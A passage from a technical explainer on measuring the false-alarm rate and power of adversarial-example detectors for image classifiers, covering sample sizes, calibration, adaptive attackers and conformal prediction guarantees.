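|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 0.7% to 9.3% |
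| 500 | 1.0 points | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | 4.0% to 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Testing 100 batches would be enough to identify a test that rejects 30% of clean data, but not to reliably distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 8%. With 2,000 batches, that difference would be about six standard errors.

If each comparison takes 100 reference images and 50 queries, 2,000 independent comparisons need 300,000 images, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. Experimenters therefore draw many random splits from the same pool. These splits are good for catching programming mistakes, but the standard error then leaves out the uncertainty from having only one pool.

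A single-input detector makes one decision per clean image, so 2,000 images measure a 5% false-alarm rate with the same standard error of about half a percentage point. Lower rates need far more images. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 100,000.

A correctly calibrated detector's false-alarm rate can also differ from the chosen level by chance. With 999 calibration images and a level of 5%, about 8% of calibration sets give a true false-alarm rate above 6%. An experimenter who measures 6% can recalibrate with different images to see whether the excess persists.

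Wan and Yang followed most of this procedure. They kept the images for fitting, calibration and testing separate, and compared file hashes to check that no image appeared in more than one set. They set each detector's threshold on the same calibration images by the same rule, and left it unchanged for all five attacks. They measured a false-alarm rate of 0.027% for their own detector and also reported an upper confidence limit of 0.037%. However, they had used the same test images in earlier reports, so choices made after seeing those results could have favoured their detector.

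Under these conditions, the LID-based detector GeoLID met its target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, with a measured rate of 0.096%, but it had low power, detecting only 22% of PGD attacks. Comparing it with the new detector is a little unfair, because GeoLID learned from 256 pairs of clean and attacked images and the new detector from 8,000.

A result of zero false alarms needs a confidence limit too. In the test on food photographs, the new detector flagged none of 2,000 clean images. A detector with a true rate of 0.15% would also flag none of them about 5% of the time, so the result can't confirm a rate of, say, 0.05%.

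### Attackers who know about the detector

Controlling the false-alarm rate is arguably the easier half of the problem, because clean images aren't chosen to evade the detector. An attacker who knows the detector can search for adversarial examples with ordinary scores. Such an attacker can get past the detector every time, even when its false-alarm rate is exactly 5%.

Calibrating a detector's false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee its power, which is the probability that it flags the inputs it is meant to detect. Magesh and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee power without knowing something about those inputs.

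Test results against adaptive attackers are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags 40% of images from an attacker who knows how it works. That is a partial success if it flags 5% of clean images, but no better than chance if it flags 40% of them. An adaptive attack doesn't change the false-alarm rate unless the attacker can add images to the calibration set.

A detector's power against adaptive attackers must be measured by experiment. Raghuram and colleagues designed an attack against detectors that, like theirs, use nearest neighbours. It searches for a small perturbation that makes the image's nearest neighbours at every layer come from the wrong class. The attacker knows everything about the classifier but may not know the detector's threshold or which layers the detector uses, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

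Some researchers try to prove limits on what an attacker can do. One approach uses conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible labels that should include the right one with a stated probability. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that standard attacks such as PGD can undermine that guarantee. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) describes several methods that restore it by bounding how much a limited perturbation can change the score. If the list normally includes every label with a score up to 1.0, and no allowed perturbation can raise a score by more than 0.2, then including labels up to 1.2 keeps the guarantee under attack. This makes the lists longer, and the proof covers only perturbations within the assumed budget. It also doesn't guarantee that the detector will recognise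 an attack.
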